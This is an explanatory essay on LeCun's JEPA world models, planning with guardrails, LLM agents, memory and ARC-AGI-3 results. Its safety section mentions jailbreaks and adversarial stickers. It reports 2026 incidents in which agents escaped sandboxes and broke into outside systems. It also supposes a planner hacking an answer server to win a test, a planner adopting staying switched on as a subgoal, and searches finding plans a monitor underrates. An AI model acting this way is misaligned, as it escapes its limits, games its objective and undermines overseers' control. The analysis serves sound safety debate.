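Benchmarks measure whether a representation is useful. Researchers can also test whether it captures the quantities that determine what happens. In a simulation of a robot arm with two joints, for example, the joint angles determine the whole picture, but the network receives only pixels. Ideally, a simple linear formula could recover both angles from the network's representation.

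Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that LeJEPA recovers such hidden quantities under certain assumptions. The quantities must be independent of one another and follow a bell curve. Each one's next value must be ρ times its present value plus random noise, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, an encoder reaches the lowest possible loss only if it outputs the true quantities, possibly rotated or mirrored.

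The proof works because distortion makes a quantity harder to predict. If ρ is 0.9, an undistorted quantity has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value. A squared version, suitably adjusted, has a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81, and a cubed version 0.73. An encoder that mixes in any such distortion therefore predicts the future less well than one that leaves the quantity unchanged. Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among the worlds they considered, the guarantee holds only for the bell curve. They checked the proofs in Lean, assuming some standard results.

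In artificial worlds that met the assumptions, the representation explained over 99.9% of the variation in as many as 2,048 hidden quantities. With the simulated arm, the match between the angles and the representation reached 95% when the poses changed at random in the way the theorem requires, but never got above 50% when the arm was moving towards goals. Goal-directed movement keeps returning to a few kinds of pose, so the angles no longer follow a bell curve. That is a problem for a method meant to learn from ordinary video, since most videos show people acting on purpose. LeCun told the Zürich audience that the theorem wasn't a general proof that the method works.

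Even when the theorem applies, the rotation can make every number in the representation a mixture of several real quantities, such as an object's position and colour. *DSReg* (2026) proposes a way to recover each quantity separately.

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), another May preprint co-authored by LeCun, tested how well these systems cope with changes. One of them was LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that uses SIGReg and predicts the effects of actions. In a simulated task, it had to push a T-shaped block into position, using its predictions to choose each move. It succeeded 50.8% of the time under normal conditions, 12% when the researchers changed the pusher's colour and 6% when they changed the background colour. Two other systems that predict representations also did worse with a new background. Maes and colleagues conclude that current world models are "still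 brittle".

A JEPA's training only encourages it to leave out details it can't predict, so it may keep irrelevant ones that it is supposed to ignore, such as the colour of the background. A coloured square that sits in the corner of the screen, for example, has nothing to do with the task but is very easy to predict. *CF-JEPA* (2026) found that LeWorldModel failed with even the smallest number of distracting objects tested, although its training images had contained distractors too. The paper proposes having the model separate what its actions can control from everything else, and this version did not collapse in any of the tests.

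### The case for generating the world

Other researchers think generating pictures and video is a good way to learn how the world works. World Labs, a company co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, takes this view. In September it introduced Atlas, a model trained on text, images, video and 3D data (World Labs' *Atlas* (2026)). Given one or more photographs and a path for a virtual camera, Atlas generates up to a minute of video of the scene. World Labs describes world models as systems that generate, reconstruct and simulate worlds, understand how these "appear, behave, and evolve", and help robots plan. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, lets a user walk around a generated scene in real time. The scene stays largely consistent for several minutes, even when the user looks away and back.

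The argument resembles the one for LLMs, which learn facts about the world because those facts help them predict text. A network that has to draw the back of a house from a photograph of the front has to learn something about the shape of houses. Generation also makes collapse much less of a problem, and people can see mistakes in an image more easily than in the list of numbers that a JEPA predicts.

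Atlas shows the strength of the approach and a difficulty with it. World Labs gave it a single photograph of a garden and asked for a view from the air. Atlas reproduced the garden accurately and made up the buildings around it. With two more photographs, it got the whole scene right. Inventing a plausible house is fine for a film, but a robot has to distinguish the real parts of a scene from the guesses, and one sharp video doesn't show which are which. Generating many videos and comparing them would help, but it would take more computing power.

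LeCun answers that video generators are not world models at all. On whether they understand the world, he told the Zürich audience, "The evidence is no." His slides for the Brown lecture define a world model as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention on a system (LeCun). Genie 3 arguably fits that definition, because it predicts what the user will see after each movement. The slides then add that the prediction must take place in an abstract representation, which rules out generators by definition. This requirement doesn't establish whether abstract prediction works better, which has to be tested by experiment.

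The most direct comparison so far favours LeCun. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compares V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 with VideoMAEv2, the pixel predictor from the surprise tests, and VideoPrism, a Google model that learns partly by matching videos to text. All the encoders were about the same size, and the researchers kept them fixed and trained the same kind of small classifier on each.

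V-JEPA 2.1 handled missing data best, recognising 46.1% of actions with large parts of the video blanked out, compared with 2.7% for VideoPrism. The V-JEPA models were also better than VideoMAEv2 at recognising when someone was only pretending to do something, such as picking up an object. This is surprising because the clue is often a tiny detail, like a gap between the fingers and the object, which a model trained on pixels should be good at detecting. When the researchers played videos backwards, the V-JEPA models were the most likely to switch their answer to the opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling. The researchers also used each encoder to control a simulated robot arm with noisy or partly hidden images. V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 83 of 180 attempts, VideoPrism in 12 and VideoMAEv2 in one.

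The models were trained on different videos, so the difference in what they predict may not explain the whole gap. Alrasheed and colleagues partly address this by showing that the first V-JEPA did almost as well as V-JEPA 2 with about a tenth of the training data, which makes the amount of data an unlikely explanation. The bigger limitation is that the pixel predictor they used for comparison, VideoMAEv2, dates from 2023 and can't represent several possible outcomes when it fills in missing pixels. It is also the only pixel predictor in the surprise tests by Garrido and colleagues. Both studies are good evidence that predicting representations beats that older method, but neither tested a modern generator such as Genie 3 or Atlas, so they can't show that LeCun is right about those.

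## Planning with a world model, and safety by guardrails

A world model only makes predictions, so a system that acts also has to decide which of the outcomes it could bring about is best. LeCun described a way to do this in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), and in 2026 he was still presenting essentially the same design as his alternative to agents built on LLMs. He claims that it can handle tasks it has never practised and that it is safe by construction.

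### The planning loop

The design has six modules, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. They are perception, a world model, a cost module, an actor, a short-term memory and a configurator, which prepares the others for the task at hand. Together they work as follows:

1. Perception turns the input from cameras and other sensors into a representation of the current state, and adds anything relevant from memory.
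2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the state after each action.
4. The cost module scores the predictions. The task objective is zero if the task is done and larger the further it is from done. Guardrail objectives add a cost for outcomes the designers want to rule out.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total cost, and the system repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has found a cheap plan.
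6. The system carries out the first action, or the first few, looks at the result and starts again.

Every module is meant to be differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change to any action would change the cost and doesn't have to find improvements by trial and error.

In the 2022 paper, the cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is fixed and plays the role of pain or hunger, while the other part is trained to estimate costs beyond the end of the plan. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that the intrinsic cost and the actor are the only modules that aren't deep neural networks trained by gradient descent. In his later talks, LeCun divides the cost into task and guardrail objectives instead.

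The loop is a form of model predictive control (MPC), which LeCun traces to work on optimal control in the 1960s. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used MPC since the 1970s. A controller predicts the temperatures and pressures that different valve settings would produce over the next hour, applies the start of the best plan, and recalculates a few minutes later. Engineers usually write the model's equations themselves or fit simple ones to measurements. In his Zürich talk, LeCun argued that this is impractical for a turbojet, a patient or a robot that handles objects, so the model has to learn from data.

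### A worked example

Suppose a robot stands at 0 on a line and has to reach 9 in three moves, each a whole number from 0 to 4. No move may end in the zone from 4 to 5. The total penalty is the squared distance between the final position and 9, plus 100 for each move that ends in the zone, plus 0.01 times the square of each move for effort.

There are 125 possible plans, so a computer can score them all. Ten of them reach 9, but seven of those end a move in the zone. The table shows four plans, including the cheapest:

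| Moves | Predicted positions | Distance cost | Guardrail cost | Effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 1 | 4, 8, 9 | 0 | 100 | 0.33 | 100.33 |
| 3, 3, 2 | 3, 6, 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 1.22 |
| 3, 4, 2 | 3, 7, 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3, 6, 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The robot therefore chooses 3, 3, 3 and makes the first move. LeCun finds planning attractive because the robot can do this without training on the task, and could use the same world model to find a new plan if the goal moved to 7 or the zone moved.

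Now suppose the floor is slippery and the robot travels 1.5 times as far as its model predicts. The first move takes it to 4.5, inside the zone. It sees where it is and plans again, choosing a move of 2, which takes it to 7.5, and then a move of 1, which takes it to 9. Replanning let the robot complete the task despite the large error in its model, but the robot still broke the guardrail.

### What the planners have done so far

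Zhou, Pan and colleagues, including LeCun, tested this kind of planning in simulated worlds in *DINO-WM* (2024). They used Meta's image encoder, DINOv2, unchanged and trained a predictor with about 19 million weights on recordings of movements and their results. They set each task by giving the system a picture of the desired outcome. The planner minimized the squared difference between the representation of that picture and the predicted representation of the final state.

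The system searched for a plan using the cross-entropy method. It drew many sequences of actions at random, scored them with the world model, kept the best, drew new sequences similar to those, and repeated the process. In 50 trials of each task, it succeeded 98% of the time at steering a ball through a maze, 96% at getting through a door into another room, 92% at moving a two-jointed arm into a given pose, and 90% at Push-T, which involves pushing a T-shaped block into position.

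DreamerV3, an earlier world model, scored 100% on the first two tasks but only 64% and 30% on the other two. The comparison is a little unfair to DreamerV3 because Zhou and colleagues trained it without rewards, which it normally learns from. Replanning helped DINO-WM most on the task with the door, where its success rate was 74% if it carried out a whole plan without checking new observations.

The system handled new layouts much better than new shapes. It succeeded 82% of the time when the researchers moved the wall and the door to places that were not in its training data, but 34% of the time when they trained it on blocks of four shapes and tested it on two others. It also needed a lot of training data. Its success rate on Push-T was 8% after training on 200 recordings and 92% after 18,500. Finding one plan took 53 seconds, which is too slow for most robots.

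Assran and colleagues tested the idea on real robots in 2025. They extended the video encoder V-JEPA 2 with a predictor that takes actions into account, and trained it on about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. They used the resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, to control two arms in different laboratories without collecting any data there. The arms always reached a target position. They grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in only 25%. When they had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, they succeeded 80% of the time with the cup and 65% with the box.

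Oddly, the system did better on the whole task than on grasping, which is part of it. Chance may account for some of the difference, since each laboratory made about ten attempts per task. The system took 16 seconds to choose each action, compared with about four minutes for Cosmos, a video-generating world model from Nvidia that Assran and colleagues tested on the same arms. Cosmos never completed the pick-and-place task. In March 2026, Mur-Labadia and colleagues reported that the improved encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, raised the success rate for grasping by 20 percentage points.

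A much smaller system has since made planning faster. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder and a predictor together, using SIGReg to prevent collapse. The model has 15 million weights and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It represents a picture as one list of 192 numbers, while DINO-WM uses 196 lists of 384 numbers, one for each patch of the picture. For Push-T, it scores up to 9,000 sequences of actions before acting, 300 in each of up to 30 rounds. Planning still takes less than a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM with the same search settings.

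LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of Push-T trials, against 92% for DINO-WM. It did slightly worse than DINO-WM at moving a cube with a simulated 3D arm, and worse at the simplest task, walking between two rooms. Its Push-T success rate fell to 87% with a larger predictor and to 78% without dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Two months later, in the stable-worldmodel tests, Maes and colleagues measured a much lower success rate, 50.8%, on a pushing task with the same block.

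Both simulated studies support LeCun's view that a world model shouldn't have to produce pictures. When the system was also trained to reconstruct the image, success on Push-T fell from 92% to 80% for DINO-WM and from 96% to 86% for LeWorldModel. The studies give less support to his preferred search method. Differentiable modules should let a system improve a plan by following the slope of the cost function, but this worked only 28% of the time for DINO-WM on Push-T, compared with 86% for random sampling without replanning. A more sophisticated slope-following method reached 84% for LeWorldModel, still below random sampling. Random sampling gets harder as the number of possible actions grows, so relying on it is a problem for controlling anything as complicated as a human hand.

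All these plans are short. LeWorldModel's plans cover 25 time steps in the simulation, and the researchers chose goals that a recorded run had reached 25 steps later, so a solution always existed. Prediction errors would have more time to build up in longer plans. V-JEPA 2-AC looked only one action ahead. To get it to pick up and move an object, the researchers divided the task into stages themselves and gave it a picture of each: the arm holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place.

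### From New York to Paris

LeCun wants the system to find such stages by itself. His example is sitting in his office at New York University and wanting to be in Paris the next day. He can't plan the journey as a series of ten-millisecond muscle movements, because a ten-hour journey would take 3.6 million of them and he doesn't know how long he will wait for a taxi.

People plan such a journey at several levels. The top-level plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport then becomes the goal for the level below, where the plan is to go down to the street and take a taxi. Going down to the street means walking to the lift, which starts with standing up, an action that needs no planning. LeCun's slides for the Brown lecture show a world model at each level. The higher models ignore more detail and predict further ahead, and each level sets goals for the one below.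 This applies JEPA's idea to time, since a model can predict further ahead if it doesn't have to include details such as traffic lights.

The difficulty is in learning the levels. A robot's recordings contain the commands sent to its motors, but no command called "go to the airport", so the system has to work out which high-level actions are useful. It also has to determine whether the level below can carry them out. If the top level doesn't account for traffic, it may choose a flight that leaves in 40 minutes, and the lower levels will find no way to catch it.

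LeCun told the Zürich audience that hierarchical planning was "an unsolved problem" and a great topic for a doctorate. The design therefore still lacks the part that would make it useful for ordinary human tasks.

### How far language-model agents get

An LLM can easily write out the top levels of the Paris plan, because people have described many such journeys. LeCun objects that it cannot check the plan. In his slides, he describes an LLM agent as a system that maps a state directly to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". If that were a serious handicap in every kind of work, such agents should fail at long tasks.

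AI agents have steadily become able to complete longer software tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and estimates the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. In its first report, in March 2025, METR estimated this length at about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was 4 hours 49 minutes. In February 2026 METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the range was 6 to 98 hours because its test contained few tasks that long. Several stronger models have come out since then.

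These figures measure how long the task takes a person, and the agent may finish much sooner. They also depend on the required success rate. At an 80% success rate, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete only tasks that take a person 27 minutes. It makes little sense to compare this directly with LeWorldModel's 25 time steps, since Claude was writing software and LeWorldModel was pushing a block, but 27 minutes is still much longer.

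Tests of pure planning show a similar improvement. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one at a time. In 2024 Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 98% of the ordinary problems, but only 53% when they replaced words such as "stack" with unrelated ones. It also solved only about 24% of ordinary problems that needed at least 20 moves. A year later, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many problems from a planning competition as LAMA, a strong conventional program that searches for plans. GPT-5's score still fell when they disguised the names in the problems.

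An LLM agent can therefore complete long tasks without a separate world model, at least when the rules are written down or the computer reports what each step did. A coding agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, but a robot that drops a glass can't undo the damage. LeCun's case for predicting consequences before acting is strongest where mistakes are serious or impossible to undo, and neither METR's tasks nor Blocksworld tests such situations much.

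### Whether guardrails make the system safe

LeCun also thinks planning would make AI safer. In Zürich he called a system with guardrail objectives "intrinsically safe" and said, "you can't jailbreak a system like this". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an LLM to do something its developers trained it not to do, for example by presenting a request for a dangerous recipe as part of a story. He argues that fine-tuning only conditions an LLM to avoid bad answers, and that there is always a way to break the conditioning. A planner has to minimise the guardrail cost every time it acts, whatever the user writes.

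He is right that this is a different kind of protection. In the worked example, no wording of the request would remove the penalty of 100 for ending a move in the zone. If the designers keep the guardrails out of the user's control, a user can change only the task. But the guarantee covers only what the model predicts. On the slippery floor, the robot minimised its guardrail cost perfectly and still ended up at 4.5.

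Control engineers deal with this by leaving a margin. If the designers know that the robot may travel up to 1.5 times as far as planned, they can require every position in that range to be outside the zone. The robot then starts with a move of 2, which takes it to 3, and continues with moves of 3 and 1, which take it to 7.5 and 9. It arrives without breaking the guardrail. But this works only if someone knows how wrong the model can be. Nobody knows this for a learned model in an ordinary home, and a change of colour alone made LeWorldModel fail most of the time.

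A search for plans also tends to find the network's mistakes, just as LeCun's search for answers does. Suppose the guardrail misses one dangerous plan in a thousand. A search that examines 9,000 dangerous shortcuts will find about nine that appear safe, and it will choose one of them if that shortcut is quicker than the safe routes.

The designers can also get the cost wrong. The rule in the example was that no move may end between 4 and 5, and the chosen plan obeys it by going straight from 3 to 6. That is fine if the rule is meant to keep the robot from stopping on a wet floor. But if a child is standing there, the robot will run into the child, and the guardrail cost will still be zero. The designers could add a rule against passing through the zone, but they would have to anticipate this case and every other case like it.

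A planner may break even a correct guardrail if breaking it only adds to the total cost the planner minimizes. Suppose the forbidden zone stretches from 4 to 8, so the robot can't get across without stopping inside it. With a penalty of 100 for stopping there, the robot stays at 3, because being six units short of the goal adds only 36. With a penalty of 10, stopping in the zone once and reaching the goal gives a lower total. LeCun said the system "has to obey and optimize" its guardrails, but obeying a guardrail is a different requirement from optimizing it. An engineer can make the planner reject every plan that it predicts will break a rule, as many MPC systems do. The robot will then sometimes have no permitted plan, and someone has to decide what it does in that case.

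Someone in the Zürich audience raised another difficulty. Engineers like MPC because they can state a constraint such as "don't bump into the wall" using positions in space, but LeCun's planner works with learned representations, in which no number is labelled as the distance to the wall. LeCun replied that engineers would train a very small network, which he called a head, to read the relevant quantity off the representation. He said this would take very few examples, and he thought two would be enough for a task objective such as whether a door is open.

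This can work only if the representation contains the quantity. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues trained similar small networks on LeWorldModel's representations of the 3D robot arm. The networks could estimate the position of the arm's hand almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99 between the estimate and the truth. For the direction the hand was facing, the correlation was only 0.12, or 0.21 with a more flexible network. The pictures did contain this information, because the same test on DINO-WM's representations gave 0.83 and 0.92. A guardrail against pointing a knife at someone would need the hand's direction, which LeWorldModel's representations had mostly lost. A JEPA's training does not ensure that it keeps the details that matter for safety.

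Harm is also much harder to define than an open door. Two pictures may be enough to show a network the difference between open and closed, but no small set of pictures covers all the ways to hurt someone. A guardrail that recognises harm in general would have to be a large trained network, with the weaknesses of other trained networks. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few stickers on a stop sign and got an image classifier to read it as a speed limit sign. Someone could try to get past a robot's guardrails in the same way, by altering objects it sees rather than typing a prompt.

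LeCun is also too pessimistic about how LLMs can be made safe. He said that fine-tuning is the only way, but developers can also use separate classifiers to check a model's prompts and answers, which is a simple kind of guardrail. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that such classifiers reduced the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. People taking part in a public challenge still got past them, so any design that relies on a learned detector could have the same weakness. By October LeCun was more relaxed about fine-tuning. According to iNews24, he told reporters in Seoul that LLMs can be fine-tuned so that they don't give dangerous answers.

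This kind of planner could well be safer than an LLM agent in a limited setting. In a chemical plant, engineers know which temperatures are dangerous, sensors measure them directly and the limits rarely change. It is much harder to see how the design could guarantee safety in a home or on the internet, where the designers can't list the dangers and the system has to recognise them through learned representations.

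### Agents that do what they are asked

In 2026, AI agents at several companies got out of their test environments and broke into outside computer systems. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried, because such incidents are "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them.

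Better sandboxes would help, but a planner with a badly written objective also goes wrong by doing exactly what it was asked to do. LeCun's proposed system would pursue its objective more single-mindedly than an LLM does, since it can only minimise its cost function. If someone asked it to get the highest score on a test, breaking into the computer that holds the answers would be a low-cost plan unless a guardrail covered it.

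Geoffrey Hinton worries about this more generally. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main concern of today's systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", and that an AI may derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people. A hierarchical planner is built to derive subgoals, and staying switched on is useful for nearly any task, so a good enough planner might include it as a subgoal unless a guardrail prevented this. LeCun's slides put guardrails at every level of the hierarchy, so they constrain the lower levels too, but the guardrails would have to cover subgoals that nobody has thought of.

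LeCun replied in Seoul that progress will be gradual, so an AI with superhuman powers won't suddenly appear and take over. He said that with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. This argument is more modest than the one about jailbreaks. Aircraft became safe through decades of testing, backup systems and crash investigations, and no single design feature guarantees their safety. The comparison gives a reason to think people can make planners safe over time, provided early failures are small enough to learn from.

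### Bengio's AI without goals

At the Delhi symposium, Yoshua Bengio proposed a different solution, which is to build an AI that has no goals. He calls it Scientist AI, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. It would learn to explain what it observes and answer questions about it with probabilities, without trying to bring about any outcome. It could be used to supervise other AI systems by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm. If the probability was above a set limit, the software would block the action.

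Both men want a model that predicts the consequences of actions, and both want to check the predictions before the system acts, but they disagree about uncertainty. Bengio wants the system to consider many explanations that fit the evidence and weight each by its probability. In the worked example, it might give a 20% probability to the floor being slippery. It would then calculate a 20% chance that a first move of 3 ends in the forbidden zone, and a limit of 1% would rule that move out. A first move of 2 would pass, because it ends at either 2 or 3. A planner that makes only one prediction for each plan would detect no risk in either move.

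In his slides, LeCun advises researchers to abandon probabilistic models in favour of energy-based ones. Comparing the energies of two outcomes shows which is better, but an energy isn't a probability, so an engineer can't directly set a limit such as a 1% chance of harm. A planner could roughly estimate that chance by running several world models and checking how often they disagree, but this helps only if they don't all make the same mistake.

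Bengio's proposal also has problems. Someone still has to define harm, although they could use a question instead of a formula. Considering every plausible explanation takes far too much computation, so a real system would have to approximate, and its probabilities could be wrong. The system would also be easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal, take it and ask again, which is roughly LeCun's loop with a person in it. If Scientist AI supervises an agent that searches for plans, the search will tend to find plans whose danger Scientist AI underestimates, just as it would with LeCun's guardrails.

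## Memory and learning from experience

A new employee usually gets better at the job over the first few months without anyone retraining them. LeCun thinks LLMs can't do this because they have no persistent memory and don't learn from experience. The two problems are connected, since a system can improve with experience only if it retains something from it.

### What a language model keeps and what it loses

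An LLM's weights stay fixed after training, so its conversations don't change the model. Its only record of the current conversation is its context, the text it is reading. The context has a maximum length, and the model loses it when the conversation ends.

Developers add longer-lasting memory outside the model. If you tell a chatbot in March that you're vegetarian and it suggests a lentil recipe in June, that's probably because software saved a note and put it back into the context, not because the model learned anything about you.

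Models can learn a surprising amount from their context. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. Google hadn't trained Gemini to translate Kalamang, but the model translated into it about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that most of the benefit in such experiments comes from the translated sentences, not the explanations of grammar. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with LeCun's remark in a conversation with a Google executive (LeCun and Manyika 2026, *Learning Abstractions*) that with LLMs "you must train the system for all situations it may encounter".

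A longer context lets a model learn more this way, but models don't use all parts of a long context equally well. In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid one relevant sentence in a long text and asked a question that shared almost no words with it. The text might mention that someone lives next to the Semper Opera House, for example, and the question would be who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o got 99% right with short texts and 70% with 32,000 tokens. Newer models do better, but a longer context still takes more computation to process.

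A store of notes can grow almost without limit, but the software has to find the right one. A note that a client's father has just died should change the tone of a sales email, but a search for notes about the product won't find it. Notes also suit facts better than skills. Someone who read everything you know about riding a bicycle still wouldn't be able to ride one.

### Changing the weights

The alternative is to keep training the model after release. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier when it is trained on something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after they trained a small network to add one to other digits, then to add two, and found that it could no longer add one.

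A network with only two weights, a and b, can show why this happens. Suppose it outputs a + b for question 1 and just a for question 2. Both weights start at 1, so it answers 2 to question 1, which is correct. Training it on question 2, whose answer is 3, raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged, because only a affects that answer. The network now gets question 2 right but answers 4 to question 1. Setting a = 3 and b = −1 would have made both answers correct, but the new training included no examples of question 1 to push b down.

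Mixing old examples with the new ones solves the problem here, and it helps in large models too. But the model then has to go back over old material whenever it learns something new. Another approach is to change only a few weights. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta tried this in 2025 with a model that has a large bank of memory slots and reads only a few of them for each token. When the model learned new facts, they updated only the slots that those facts used unusually heavily. Its score on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they updated all the weights. The model had about a billion weights, far fewer than a leading LLM.

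Learning the new material is also difficult. The same year, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a model on a passage, then had it answer questions about the passage without the text in front of it. Training on the passage itself raised accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to write better study notes and train on those, which raised accuracy to 47%. But as the model worked through more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

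Researchers have had more success training a model for one set of problems at the moment it has to solve them. Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-1 test shows a few pairs of coloured grids linked by a hidden rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, says in its 2025 results that a system called SOAR solves up to 52% of the puzzles by training an LLM on its own attempts. Another system, CompressARC, starts untrained, learns from a single puzzle at a time and solves 20–34%. Vakde reports in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that a small transformer was trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only about a thousand puzzles.

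These systems learn from very little data, which is what LeCun wants. But they train for a test and then stop, so they don't show that a model can keep learning for months. Ordinary LLMs have also overtaken them on the puzzles. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, after learning from vastly more text.

Even a good method for learning from experience would cause practical problems for a company whose model serves millions of people. If all customers share one set of weights, the model could learn one customer's secrets and repeat them to another. Separate weights for each customer would avoid this, but at considerable expense. A safety test before release is also less informative if the model keeps changing afterwards.

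### Testing how fast a system learns

In Delhi, LeCun said he would measure intelligence by how quickly a system learns new skills and whether it can do a new task at the first attempt. In Zürich he quoted a saying usually credited to the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is what you do when you don't know, and admitted that Piaget never said it. LeCun added that engineers can solve any particular task if they spend enough time on it. A fair test therefore has to use tasks that the engineers haven't seen.

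ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, comes close to this. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. On each turn, the player receives a 64 × 64 grid of squares in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and even the goal by trying things. ARC Prize defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is very nearly LeCun's own definition of intelligence.

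The score depends on how many actions a player needs, so trying everything at random does badly. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A system scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline. Most people would score less than 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

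At first the models were hopeless. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores below half a percent for both. After going through 160 attempts, the foundation found that the models often understood what a single action did but had the wrong idea of the game as a whole. They also abandoned correct hypotheses and clung to wrong ones. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) then reported 30.2% in July, and the scores have since risen much further. The latest ones in this table come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on results that the foundation released on 4 December:

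| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |

The two set-ups differ in what the model remembers. In the standard one, it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it keeps its private reasoning from earlier turns, and a summary replaces older material when the context fills up. OpenAI had found in July that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning was disappearing after every move, so the model had to work the game out afresh each time. Its oldest moves were also dropping out of the context. Fixing both problems raised its score on the published games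 from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is only half right to attribute Astra's near-perfect result to this surrounding software. The weights were the same in both set-ups, and the software supplied no hints about the games, only the model's own earlier thoughts. A person who forgot all their reasoning between moves would play badly too. But the 30-point gap does support LeCun's complaint about memory, because a model that was good at deciding what to write down wouldn't lose that much when it had to rely on its notes.

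The result is much stronger evidence against LeCun's view on speed of learning. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra also seems to have done what LeCun says LLMs don't do. It wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote programs to model how guards moved in a maze and checked the programs' predictions against what happened.

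Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this procedure explicit in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their software has an LLM write the game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and use it to search for a plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the published games this way, with its weights unchanged. The team reran games with poor results at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, which inflated the result a little, but not enough to account for a rise from 13%. The method closely resembles LeCun's planning loop, except that a language model writes the world model in code.

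These scores may partly reflect training on similar games, which labs can do now that the format is public. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 was far ahead of Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3, but its score of 43.4 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, was statistically level with Fable 5's. Some of its gain on ARC-AGI-3 therefore looks specific to that format.

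The games are also predictable, since the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and the model has unlimited time between moves, which a cyclist doesn't. LeCun could fairly object that this is still symbol manipulation, but it isn't retrieval, and it shows that an LLM doesn't need training on each new task.

The games don't test whether learning lasts. A person who has played ten of them will probably be quicker at the eleventh, and may still remember the first one a month later. Astra starts every game with the same weights. It learns quickly within a game, but afterward loses what it learned unless someone saves its notes.

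### LeCun's plan for a system that keeps learning

LeCun's 2022 design includes a memory module, which he compares to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form new memories. The module stores pairs of lists of numbers, with each pair made up of a key and a value. When the system sends a query, the module measures how well it matches each key, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values. If one key matches far better than the others, the result is almost exactly its value. In Zürich, LeCun said the world model needs memory because cameras show only what is in front of the robot, and memory has to fill in the rest.

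The module also helps the system learn which situations turn out badly. If a robot tips a cup and incurs a high cost three seconds later, it can look up the earlier state and learn to expect that cost next time.

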